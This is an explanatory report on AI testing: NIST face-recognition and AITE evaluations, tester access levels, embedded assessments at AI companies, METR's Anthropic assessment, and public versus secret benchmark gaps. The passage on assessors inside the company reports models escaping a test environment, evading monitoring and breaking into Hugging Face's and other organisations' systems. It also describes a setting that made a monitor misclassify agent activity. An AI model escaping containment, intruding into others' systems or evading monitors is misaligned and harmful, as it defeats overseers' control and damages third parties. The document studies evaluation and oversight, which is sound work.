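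The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, stressed how low the error rates were in absolute terms. On mugshots, only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group. Low rates are reassuring when the software compares just two photographs, but false matches add up in a search. If each comparison has a probability *f* of a false match, a search through *N* people produces at least one with probability

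1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or about *N* × *f* when that is small.

Grother gives the example of a casino that compares its visitors with 500 known cheats. At one false match per million comparisons, it wrongly flags 1 visitor in 2,000, or five a day if 10,000 people come. For a group whose false match rate is 100 times higher, it would wrongly flag about 1 in 20. (Some search algorithms avoid this growth in errors.)

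### Why vendors' figures did not show the gaps

Vendors could have measured these differences themselves, but the usual ways of reporting accuracy hide them. One is to give a single false match rate for everybody. Apple, for instance, gives a rate of about 1 in 1,000,000 for Face ID and warns that the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

The false positive rate also depends on which faces the tester compares. Two people picked at random often differ in sex, age or ancestry, which makes them easy to tell apart. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race raised one leading algorithm's false positive rate about a hundredfold. A vendor that tests on random pairs will therefore report a far lower rate than the one that applies to two young women from the same country,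 for example.

Even researchers who compared groups often missed the problem. Most academic studies reported false negatives at a fixed false positive rate. In a comparison of groups, this means setting a separate threshold for each group to equalize their false positive rates, which removes the difference that NIST found. Real systems almost always use one threshold for everybody.

A company would also need a large, consistent set of reliably labelled photographs of, for example, elderly Nigerian women. Governments have such photographs because they issue visas and guard borders. Access to them was probably NIST's biggest advantage. Academic teams had already reported higher false positive rates for African American and Asian faces, in studies of four algorithms each. NIST extended the finding to most of the industry and published figures for each company's software.

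### What has happened since 2019

NIST now runs its face recognition tests continuously. In 2022 it published a follow-up report on how to summarise demographic differences. A table in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, gives the best and worst false match rates for each algorithm that compares two photographs, across 50 groups (five regions, five age ranges and two sexes).

Overall accuracy has improved a great deal. Grother shows two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, that two algorithms from 2014 failed to match and newer ones from 2024 and 2025 matched easily. But in June 2026 Grother reported that false match rates still depended on demographic group for most of the algorithms that developers submit. A 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35. Its rate for Nigerian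 women over 65 was 1 in 72, more than 200 times as high.

Publishing the gaps by name did not close them within seven years, and the test itself may be part of the reason. Grother and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that developers' main incentive in NIST's evaluations was to reduce false negatives overall. Companies seem to have improved most on the number that decided their ranking, as AI developers do with benchmarks.

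### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies much the same procedure to general AI models. The programme uses "blind data", which developers have not seen, and NIST (2026) says that keeping the data in a closed environment reduces the risk of contamination.

Participants can be data owners or model developers, and both start by emailing NIST and completing a participation agreement. A data owner can supply a meaningful task and an original dataset that nobody else can access, and receives measurements of how well leading models perform the task. A developer can submit any model that works with NIST's interface, and learns how it compares with others on the same data. NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category for government material that is sensitive but not classified.

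In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) promises to publish each eligible model's name, its scores and their margins of error. NIST's *AITE Overview* adds that results for all submitted systems will appear with the name of the organisation that entered each one. A developer that enters therefore can't hide a poor result, though it can choose not to enter.

The first three tasks involve images. The table gives the number of trials in each task and the results of the only model listed in NIST's *AITE Test Results* in mid-August 2026. Lower scores are better, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

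| Task | What the model has to do | Trials | Scoring | Example Model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Look at a plot of measurements from a tiny electronic device and give the probabilities that it shows two quantum dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Human genome variant curation | Look at an image of DNA data and decide whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.56 (0.55–0.57) |
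| Public safety event recognition | Look at three frames from a video and decide whether they show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted sum of two error rates | 0.07 (0.03–0.10) |

NIST's "Example Model 1" is an unnamed open-source model from autumn 2025 that did badly on at least two tasks. According to the genome test's specification (NIST, 2026), the score is the average of the rate at which a model accepts faulty lists and the rate at which it rejects correct ones. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5, so the model did worse than guessing. Reversing all its answers would have given a score of 0.44. In the quantum dot test, always giving each of the three possibilities a probability of one-third would also have beaten the model, with a score no worse than 0.22, assuming that NIST averages the squared error over the three probabilities in the usual way. The model's public safety score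 looks much better, but the score for guessing on that task depends on how NIST weights the two kinds of error.

Readers can infer little about the best current models from results for one unnamed model. The programme is in the first of four planned phases, and in this phase NIST will accept only a very limited number of additional tests and models. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks and datasets and a fully automated system.

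### How far the precedent carries over

Face matching suits this kind of testing unusually well. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and government records show which, apart from occasional errors such as one person filed under two identities. The test also closely resembles the software's actual use. No list of right answers covers everything a general model does, which includes writing essays, repairing programs and answering medical questions.

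AITE avoids this by choosing narrow tasks whose answers experts can settle. In the genome test, for example, the answers come from several DNA sequencing technologies, and experts have confirmed them. This keeps much of the rigour of the face tests, but each result covers only one small ability. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, and says that some generalisation may become possible once the agency has many datasets.

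Suitable data are also harder to find. Governments already had millions of labelled photographs that they needed for other purposes. No agency has a comparable stock of business plans with agreed marks, for example, so NIST has to ask data owners for contributions. Those contributions will largely determine which abilities AITE can test. The tests may also become too easy sooner. Distinguishing similar faces has remained difficult for years, whereas AI models have reached near-maximum scores on many benchmarks much faster.

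Misuse is a worse fit still, because testing for it takes red-teaming rather than a fixed set of questions.

The face tests already had some limits. NIST tests algorithms, not finished products, and the 2019 study left out surveillance video and the people who review possible matches. A buyer who relied only on an algorithm's ranking would not know how well those reviewers do their job, which matters a great deal. Grother discusses two cases, in Michigan and New Jersey, in which police arrested the wrong man after a face search.

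NIST's practice of reporting errors separately for each group should transfer more easily. A general model that averages 91% might fail far more often on questions in Swahili or about medicine for small children. The average would hide this, just as a single false match rate hid the difference between the rates for Polish men and Nigerian women.

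## How is a model handed over, and what access do the testers get?

NIST can run face recognition software on its own computers because developers send it a copy. The developer of a closed AI model usually keeps the model and gives the testers an account. The testers send prompts to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), the kind of connection customers' programs use, and record the replies. How much they can learn depends on what the developer lets the account do, and for how long.

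### The agreement and its scope

The US centre's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. On May 5, 2026, when it was still called CAISI, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said both older partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding.

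The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do other research with the developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That number is hard to interpret because NIST did not say how many models it covers or how long the evaluations took.

CAISI's tests under these agreements concentrate on abilities that matter for national security. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. This gives the centre a way to draw on knowledge of weapons and hacking that its own staff may lack. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where a weapons specialist could presumably ask a model secret questions without leaving them in the developer's ordinary records. NIST did not explain how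 a model gets into such a setting, or say whether this has happened yet. (The voluntary federal hacking tests that Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported in August are a separate matter.)

Private testers also work under individual agreements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can strongly influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the testers publish.

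### Testing without the safeguards

NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also switch off the filters that scan prompts and replies.

Suppose a tester asks the ordinary version of a model 100 questions about making a virus more infectious, and it refuses every one. The tester still can't tell how many it could have answered correctly. The helpful-only version might answer 70 correctly, which shows how much harm the model could do if someone got round its safeguards. Testers also need the ordinary version, to find out how hard those safeguards are to get round.

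### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three kinds. With black-box access, testers can send prompts and read the replies, and sometimes the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Access to a helpful-only model still counts as black-box if testers can only prompt it and read what it writes.

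Grey-box access gives testers a limited view inside the model. A language model writes its reply in small pieces, calculating a probability for every possible next piece as it goes. Testers may see these probabilities. They may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. A model that seems unable to help with a task can sometimes do so after a little fine-tuning.

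White-box access means full access to a model's workings, including its activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a prompt. Testers can look for signs that the model is hiding something, or change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Charnock and colleagues found no case in which outside evaluators had this access to a closed model. Most of the evidence for its value comes from open-weight models, which anyone can study this way without permission.

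They proposed their levels in January 2026 because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define exactly what that is. Each level matches one of three standards of practice mentioned in the code.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the EU code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |
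| Access to the model | Black-box, including a helpful-only version, the model's reasoning and the ability to turn filters off | Adds grey-box access, such as fine-tuning and output probabilities | Adds white-box access |
| Information | The model's standing instructions, topics in its training data, and how its safeguards work | Adds a detailed description of the developer's own test methods | Adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
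| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with significantly greater abilities | Models whose release depends on the results, among others |

The levels are a proposal with no official status. Charnock and colleagues inferred current practice from public documents, so they may have missed access that companies gave privately. They treat 20 business days as the minimum for most tests under the code, and many testers have had far less time.

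### What UK AISI gets

UK AISI and CAISI have had similar access to the safeguards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The two companies gave both bodies several versions of their filters, the scores the filters assigned, descriptions of how the safeguards fit together, and lists of known weaknesses. Testers can tell from the scores whether a rewritten prompt came close to getting through, whereas an ordinary attacker sees only that it failed. Charnock and colleagues count this as second-level access.

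UK AISI has had much less time than the second level calls for. In 2025, it and Apollo Research, a private testing group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements doesn't specify how long CAISI gets, so we can't compare its testing time with UK AISI's. UK AISI's budget is roughly eight times CAISI's, but it didn't get even the 20 days in the EU code. A larger budget can pay for more staff to work in parallel, but the developer decides when testers get access and when the model is released.

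### How thin access leads to a false "not capable"

In this kind of test, a false negative is a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability it actually has. Refusals, as in the virus example, and rate limits, which restrict how many requests an account can make in a given time, can both cause false negatives.

Suppose that a model can break into a certain type of computer network but succeeds in only 5% of attempts. A tester who makes *n* attempts will see no successes at all with probability

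(1 − 0.05)^*n*.

If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts at a task, a tester who makes 20 attempts has a 36% chance of seeing it fail every time. Twenty failures would rule out only success rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the tester must make 59 attempts. If each takes six hours and the account allows two at once, the tester needs about seven and a half days of continuous running. UK AISI had less time than that for all its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a criminal could keep trying without a deadline.

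Deeper access can sometimes reduce the number of attempts a tester needs to run. If a model answers a multiple-choice question directly, without reasoning first, a tester who can see its probabilities can tell from one reply how often it would choose the right answer, even if that is only 5% of the time. There's no shortcut this simple for testing whether a model can break into a network, because that takes many steps whose results depend on the target. Reading the model's reasoning can still help, because it may show that the model declined to try.

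More access to the model doesn't help if the tests are too easy. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR said it could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment relied partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

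METR relied even more on the developer when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Its preliminary assessment (METR, 2026) was based mainly on background about earlier models and material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own. Assessors working this way can notice when a company draws the wrong conclusion from its data, but they are much less likely to notice errors in the data itself.

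Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much an audit relies on trusting the company. They describe the lowest level as the best that audits achieved in practice as of January 2026. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

### What goes wrong during a test

The most common complaint is that testers get too little time. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious flaws, because they must use existing tests and prompts. They usually have no time to build a scaffold suited to the new model, or to repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. METR had API access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, half the period in the EU code.

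Some apparent model failures come from the interface. Comparing several hosting companies allowed Epoch AI to discover that some cut off long answers. Testers of an unreleased model have only the developer's interface and may be among the first outsiders to use it, so they can easily mistake a fault in the interface for a limit of the model.

Developers often keep working on a model until shortly before its release, so the version that testers examine may differ from the one that the public gets. If the developer swaps versions during testing, the early and late results come from different models, and the testers may not know. A longer testing period makes this worse, because testing starts on an older version. Repeating a few of the most important tests on the final version would help, if the developer supplies it in time.

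Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's accurate conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

### The report, the fixes and later tests

Testers usually show their findings to the developer before publishing them. For Mythos 5.1, METR wrote a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary then appeared in Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a new model and its testing. This process lets the developer correct mistakes, but it also lets the developer help write the account of how its own model was tested.

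A private report also gives the developer time to repair a weakness before attackers hear of it. NIST says the CAISI agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to fix. CAISI and UK AISI have both found flaws in safeguards that developers then repaired.

After release, anyone can test a model through an ordinary account, but with the filters on and the usual rate limits. To repeat a capability test under the original conditions, a tester needs special access again. The CAISI agreements provide for assessment after release. The EU code goes further in one respect by requiring developers to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' reasoning, for monitoring after release.

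### Why developers hold back

Companies limit testers' access partly to protect trade secrets. Researchers have shown that the probabilities a model returns can reveal details of its design, and an outsider with enough access to its workings might reconstruct some of its parameters. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Leaks could also help criminals. A tester who studies a company's filters ends up with a list of ways to get past them, and a helpful-only model would be useful to a hacker. In March 2026 thieves stole a key that the evaluator METR used to access public models through an API, and ran up a large bill (METR, 2026). In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information was taken in either case, but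 it called both incidents near-misses. A stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more serious.

Testing also takes up the time of the developer's employees. Lawyers have to negotiate terms, and engineers have to set up accounts and answer questions, often while they are preparing the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard agreements and a single contact person to reduce this burden. For security, they recommend closing accounts automatically, recording what testers do and giving each tester only the access they need. Grey-box and even some white-box tests can run through an API, so the parameters never leave the developer's servers.

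Software can also protect both sides' data, as Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot aims to do. One approach is to run the test in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer. In March 2026 CAISI made a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with several organisations' private data. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the aim is to allow rigorous tests even when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues thought such tools still needed to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate.

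### Assessors inside the company

In July 2026 OpenAI models in internal testing escaped from their sealed test environment, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached the internet through badly configured test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems. Testing a finished model through an API would not have revealed the weaknesses in the developers' systems that allowed these incidents.

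*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside the company, with access like its employees have. The evaluators could then examine live systems, read internal documents and question the people who build the safeguards. Bank and nuclear inspectors already work on site.

METR tried this first at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. The employee found that changing one software setting could make the monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity, which made the system much less likely to check that activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to someone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider with an API account would almost certainly have missed it.

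A second assessment shows that working on site doesn't guarantee deep access. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could ask how the company had compiled its data, and they requested fuller records when the first set had gaps. But they couldn't question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In October METR published the results of a longer exercise, in which one employee from each group spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

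Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A developer that refused a request for information would have to tell the evaluators why. It could remove sensitive passages from the reports, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The evaluators would say whether the missing material affected their conclusions. Serious problems that the developer did not resolve would go to its board or another oversight body.

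Evaluators in the building may overhear things unrelated to their task, so the proposal includes company-owned computers, separate workspaces and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Legal exposure is harder to avoid. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a US court ordered it to hand over its security consultant's report, and an AI company might fear a similar order. Charnock and colleagues mention one remedy, a clause letting the developer withdraw before publication, but it would defeat much of the purpose of the evaluation because companies would be most tempted to use it when the findings were bad.

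Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and each one working inside a company is one fewer to test models before release. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless committed to hosting embedded evaluators. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

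### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest example so far of what testers can achieve with deep access and how little of their evidence may reach the public. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR, but it gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

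METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not use the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. In the terms of the January proposal, METR had a great deal of information but not even black-box access to those models.

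METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. In METR's main analysis, scores on the index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

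The unreleased models made an important difference to the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be read as showing one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. Adding the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely. Outside testers with access only to released models could not have seen this.

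METR could also compare Anthropic's public risk report with the private version. In the public report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, though more likely that it was lower. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

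Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely, even when they were awkward for Anthropic, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But the redactions prevented readers from checking how METR had reached its conclusions, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports.

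Redactions had mattered much less in METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. Sato, who works at METR, said the missing material was some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist and background on an interim report, none of which affected the conclusions. At Anthropic in 2026, the missing material included an analysis of what might slow the company's progress, which a reader would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. Mowshowitz was willing to accept them to get the report at all, but suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

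## What happens to scores when the test questions are secret?

The gap between two models can be much larger when the questions are secret. In July 2026 CAISI compared GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two were close on a public programming benchmark, but GPT-5.5 was far ahead on one that CAISI keeps secret. Contamination is an obvious possible explanation, because a model can't have memorised questions that its developer never had, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

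### GLM-5.2 on a public and a secret test

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives results for nine capability benchmarks, of which only PortBench is secret. In PortBench, the model gets a working command-line program in one programming language and has to rewrite it in another. CAISI reports the percentage of hidden test cases that the new program passes. For SWE-bench Verified, the public benchmark of real bugs, CAISI also reports the percentage of test cases that the model's code passes.

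The table shows results for seven models. The figures for GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 come from the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) published in May.

| Model | Developer | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (secret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 73 | 41 |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 79 | 60 |
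| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 89.6 | 80.1 |

GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 5.7 points on the public test and by 36.3 points on the secret one. Points can mislead here, because a rise from 89% to 99% removes nearly all of a model's failures, while a rise from 50% to 60% removes only a fifth of them. Odds allow for this. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so GPT-5.5's odds compare with GLM-5.2's as follows:

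SWE-bench Verified: (0.810 / 0.190) ÷ (0.753 / 0.247) ≈ 1.4

PortBench: (0.780 / 0.220) ÷ (0.417 / 0.583) ≈ 5.0

The gap is about twice its standard error on SWE-bench Verified but about seven times its standard error on PortBench. These ratios are rough, because several test cases belong to the same task and tend to pass or fail together, but chance can't explain the difference between them.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 somewhere between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench it was well behind even the older Opus 4.6.

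### Why this does not prove contamination

If GLM-5.2 had memorised some of the SWE-bench repairs, its score would be too high on the public benchmark but not on the secret questions. Tuning the model on thousands of problems that resemble the public benchmark, without including any of the real questions, would have a similar effect, because the model would improve more at that kind of problem than at programming in general.

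The faults in SWE-bench Verified provide another explanation. OpenAI's audit suggested that about 16% of its problems had tests that rejected correct work. If GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both failed all of these, they would have passed about 90% and 96% of the rest, and the ratio of their odds would be about 3 instead of 1.4. That assumption is too strong, since two of Anthropic's models scored above 84%, but it shows how faulty questions can push the scores of good models together. The public test may therefore understate a real gap even if Z.ai did not cheat.

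The tasks are different too. A SWE-bench repair is usually a small change to a large project that already works, while PortBench requires the model to write a whole program. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored almost the same as GLM-5.2 on both tests, so the pattern isn't peculiar to Chinese developers and may be how weaker models perform on longer tasks.

Anthropic's results are harder to explain by the length of the job. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79% to 87%, but the score on PortBench hardly moved. If the odds of success had improved as much on PortBench, its score would have risen to about 73%. Opus 4.8 also beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but clearly lost to it on PortBench, which is secret. Either Anthropic improved a skill that PortBench doesn't test, or its public score benefited from memorisation or tuning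 as well. OpenAI had already found that models from three American companies could recite parts of SWE-bench Verified, so there is no reason to suspect only Z.ai.

Wide gaps also appear on public tests. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 3.7 times GLM-5.2's on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking puzzles, and 2.5 times GLM-5.2's on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. CAISI (2025) had found a similar gap with Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi scored within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but it solved 40.0% of the hacking tasks in Cybench, another public test, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. In these comparisons, the gap was wider when the model had to act in many steps, whether or not the questions were secret.

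A cleaner experiment would use two sets of questions of the same kind and difficulty, one public and one secret. If a model did much better on the public set, contamination or tuning to those questions would be the likely cause. CAISI's secret and public tests cover different skills, so its results are consistent with contamination but can't measure it.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It counts two of them as held-out, meaning that developers have not had access to the questions. These are PortBench and part of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation calls this part "semi-private" because a few outside companies may have seen the tasks.

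V4 was within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, and 5 to 7 points behind on two science tests and SWE-bench Verified. It did much worse on the other three:

- PortBench: 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5;
- ARC-AGI-2: 46%, against 79%;
- CTF-Archive-Diamond: 32%, against 71%.

Overall, CAISI found V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly 8 months earlier. By CAISI's reading, DeepSeek's published benchmark results placed V4 higher, about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

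DeepSeek's own conclusion was more modest than its benchmark results. Its technical paper put V4 about 3 to 6 months behind the best models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). DeepSeek and CAISI therefore agreed that V4 was behind, but their estimates of the gap differed by 2 to 5 months.

V4 performed worst on benchmarks DeepSeek had left out of its paper. DeepSeek may have reported results selectively, or it may have concentrated on the abilities it meant to report. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them because V4 did badly.

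CAISI also compared costs, which benchmark scores don't show. It chose GPT-5.4 mini as the nearest American equivalent and looked at tasks that both models solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

### Item response theory

CAISI derives one lag from the nine scores using item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions on a single scale. A student who answers ten hard questions correctly therefore gets more credit than one who answers ten easy ones, even if they sat different exams.

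CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as a question. Model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model's chance of success is

*pᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as ability falls below it. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the successes and failures. For the V4 evaluation, CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some benchmarks that it no longer runs on new models.

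The odds of success under this formula are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, where 400 points mean a tenfold difference in odds:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400).

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times (10^1.15) V4's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), V4 solves it about 7% of the time (odds of 1 to 14).

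The same 460 points correspond to a much smaller difference in success rates on easier tasks. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 99% of the time, V4 should solve it about 88% of the time. A buyer whose work is mostly easy might barely notice the difference, particularly if someone checks the results.

Each score has a 95% confidence interval of 28 points either way. If the errors are independent, the difference is probably between 420 and 500 points, and the ratio of odds between about 11 and 18. These ranges cover only the statistical error in fitting the formula to these benchmarks. A different choice of benchmarks could move the result outside them.

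The ratio of 14 is also larger than any ratio we get directly from the percentages, except on one mathematics test where GPT-5.5 had a perfect score. On PortBench, for example, GPT-5.5's odds were only about 4.5 times V4's. One reason is that a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose GPT-5.5 solves 99.9% of the easier half of the tasks and 50% of the harder half. A model with one-fourteenth of its odds on every task would solve 98.6% and 6.7%. The averages are 75% and 53%, and the odds calculated from them are only 2.7 times as high for GPT-5.5. Item response theory avoids this problem by modeling each task separately.

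The other possible reason is that the formula doesn't fit very well. CAISI uses the simplest version, which describes each task only by its difficulty. This version assumes that a stronger model has the same advantage, in odds, on every task. But V4 equalled GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest (both scored 96%) and was far behind at hacking, so GPT-5.5's advantage clearly depends on the subject. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. For a model with uneven abilities, though, the 800 points are an average that may not describe its performance in any one domain.

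CAISI's last step is to convert the gap in points into months. It plots the scores of leading models against their release dates, draws a straight trend line for each country, and measures how far apart in time the two lines are. The result shows the age of the American models that V4 could match, not how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best.

### Other estimates of the lag

UK AISI's estimate covers only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

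UK AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. The models had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The institute also used simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. On one of these, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

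How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on whether the questions are public, according to *How far behind are open models?*, a study by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark. The study used 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. For each one, it set score thresholds, usually 5 points apart, and recorded when the first closed model and the first open-weight model passed each threshold. For example, DeepSeek R1 passed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had passed 4.3 months earlier. By this method, the latest open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

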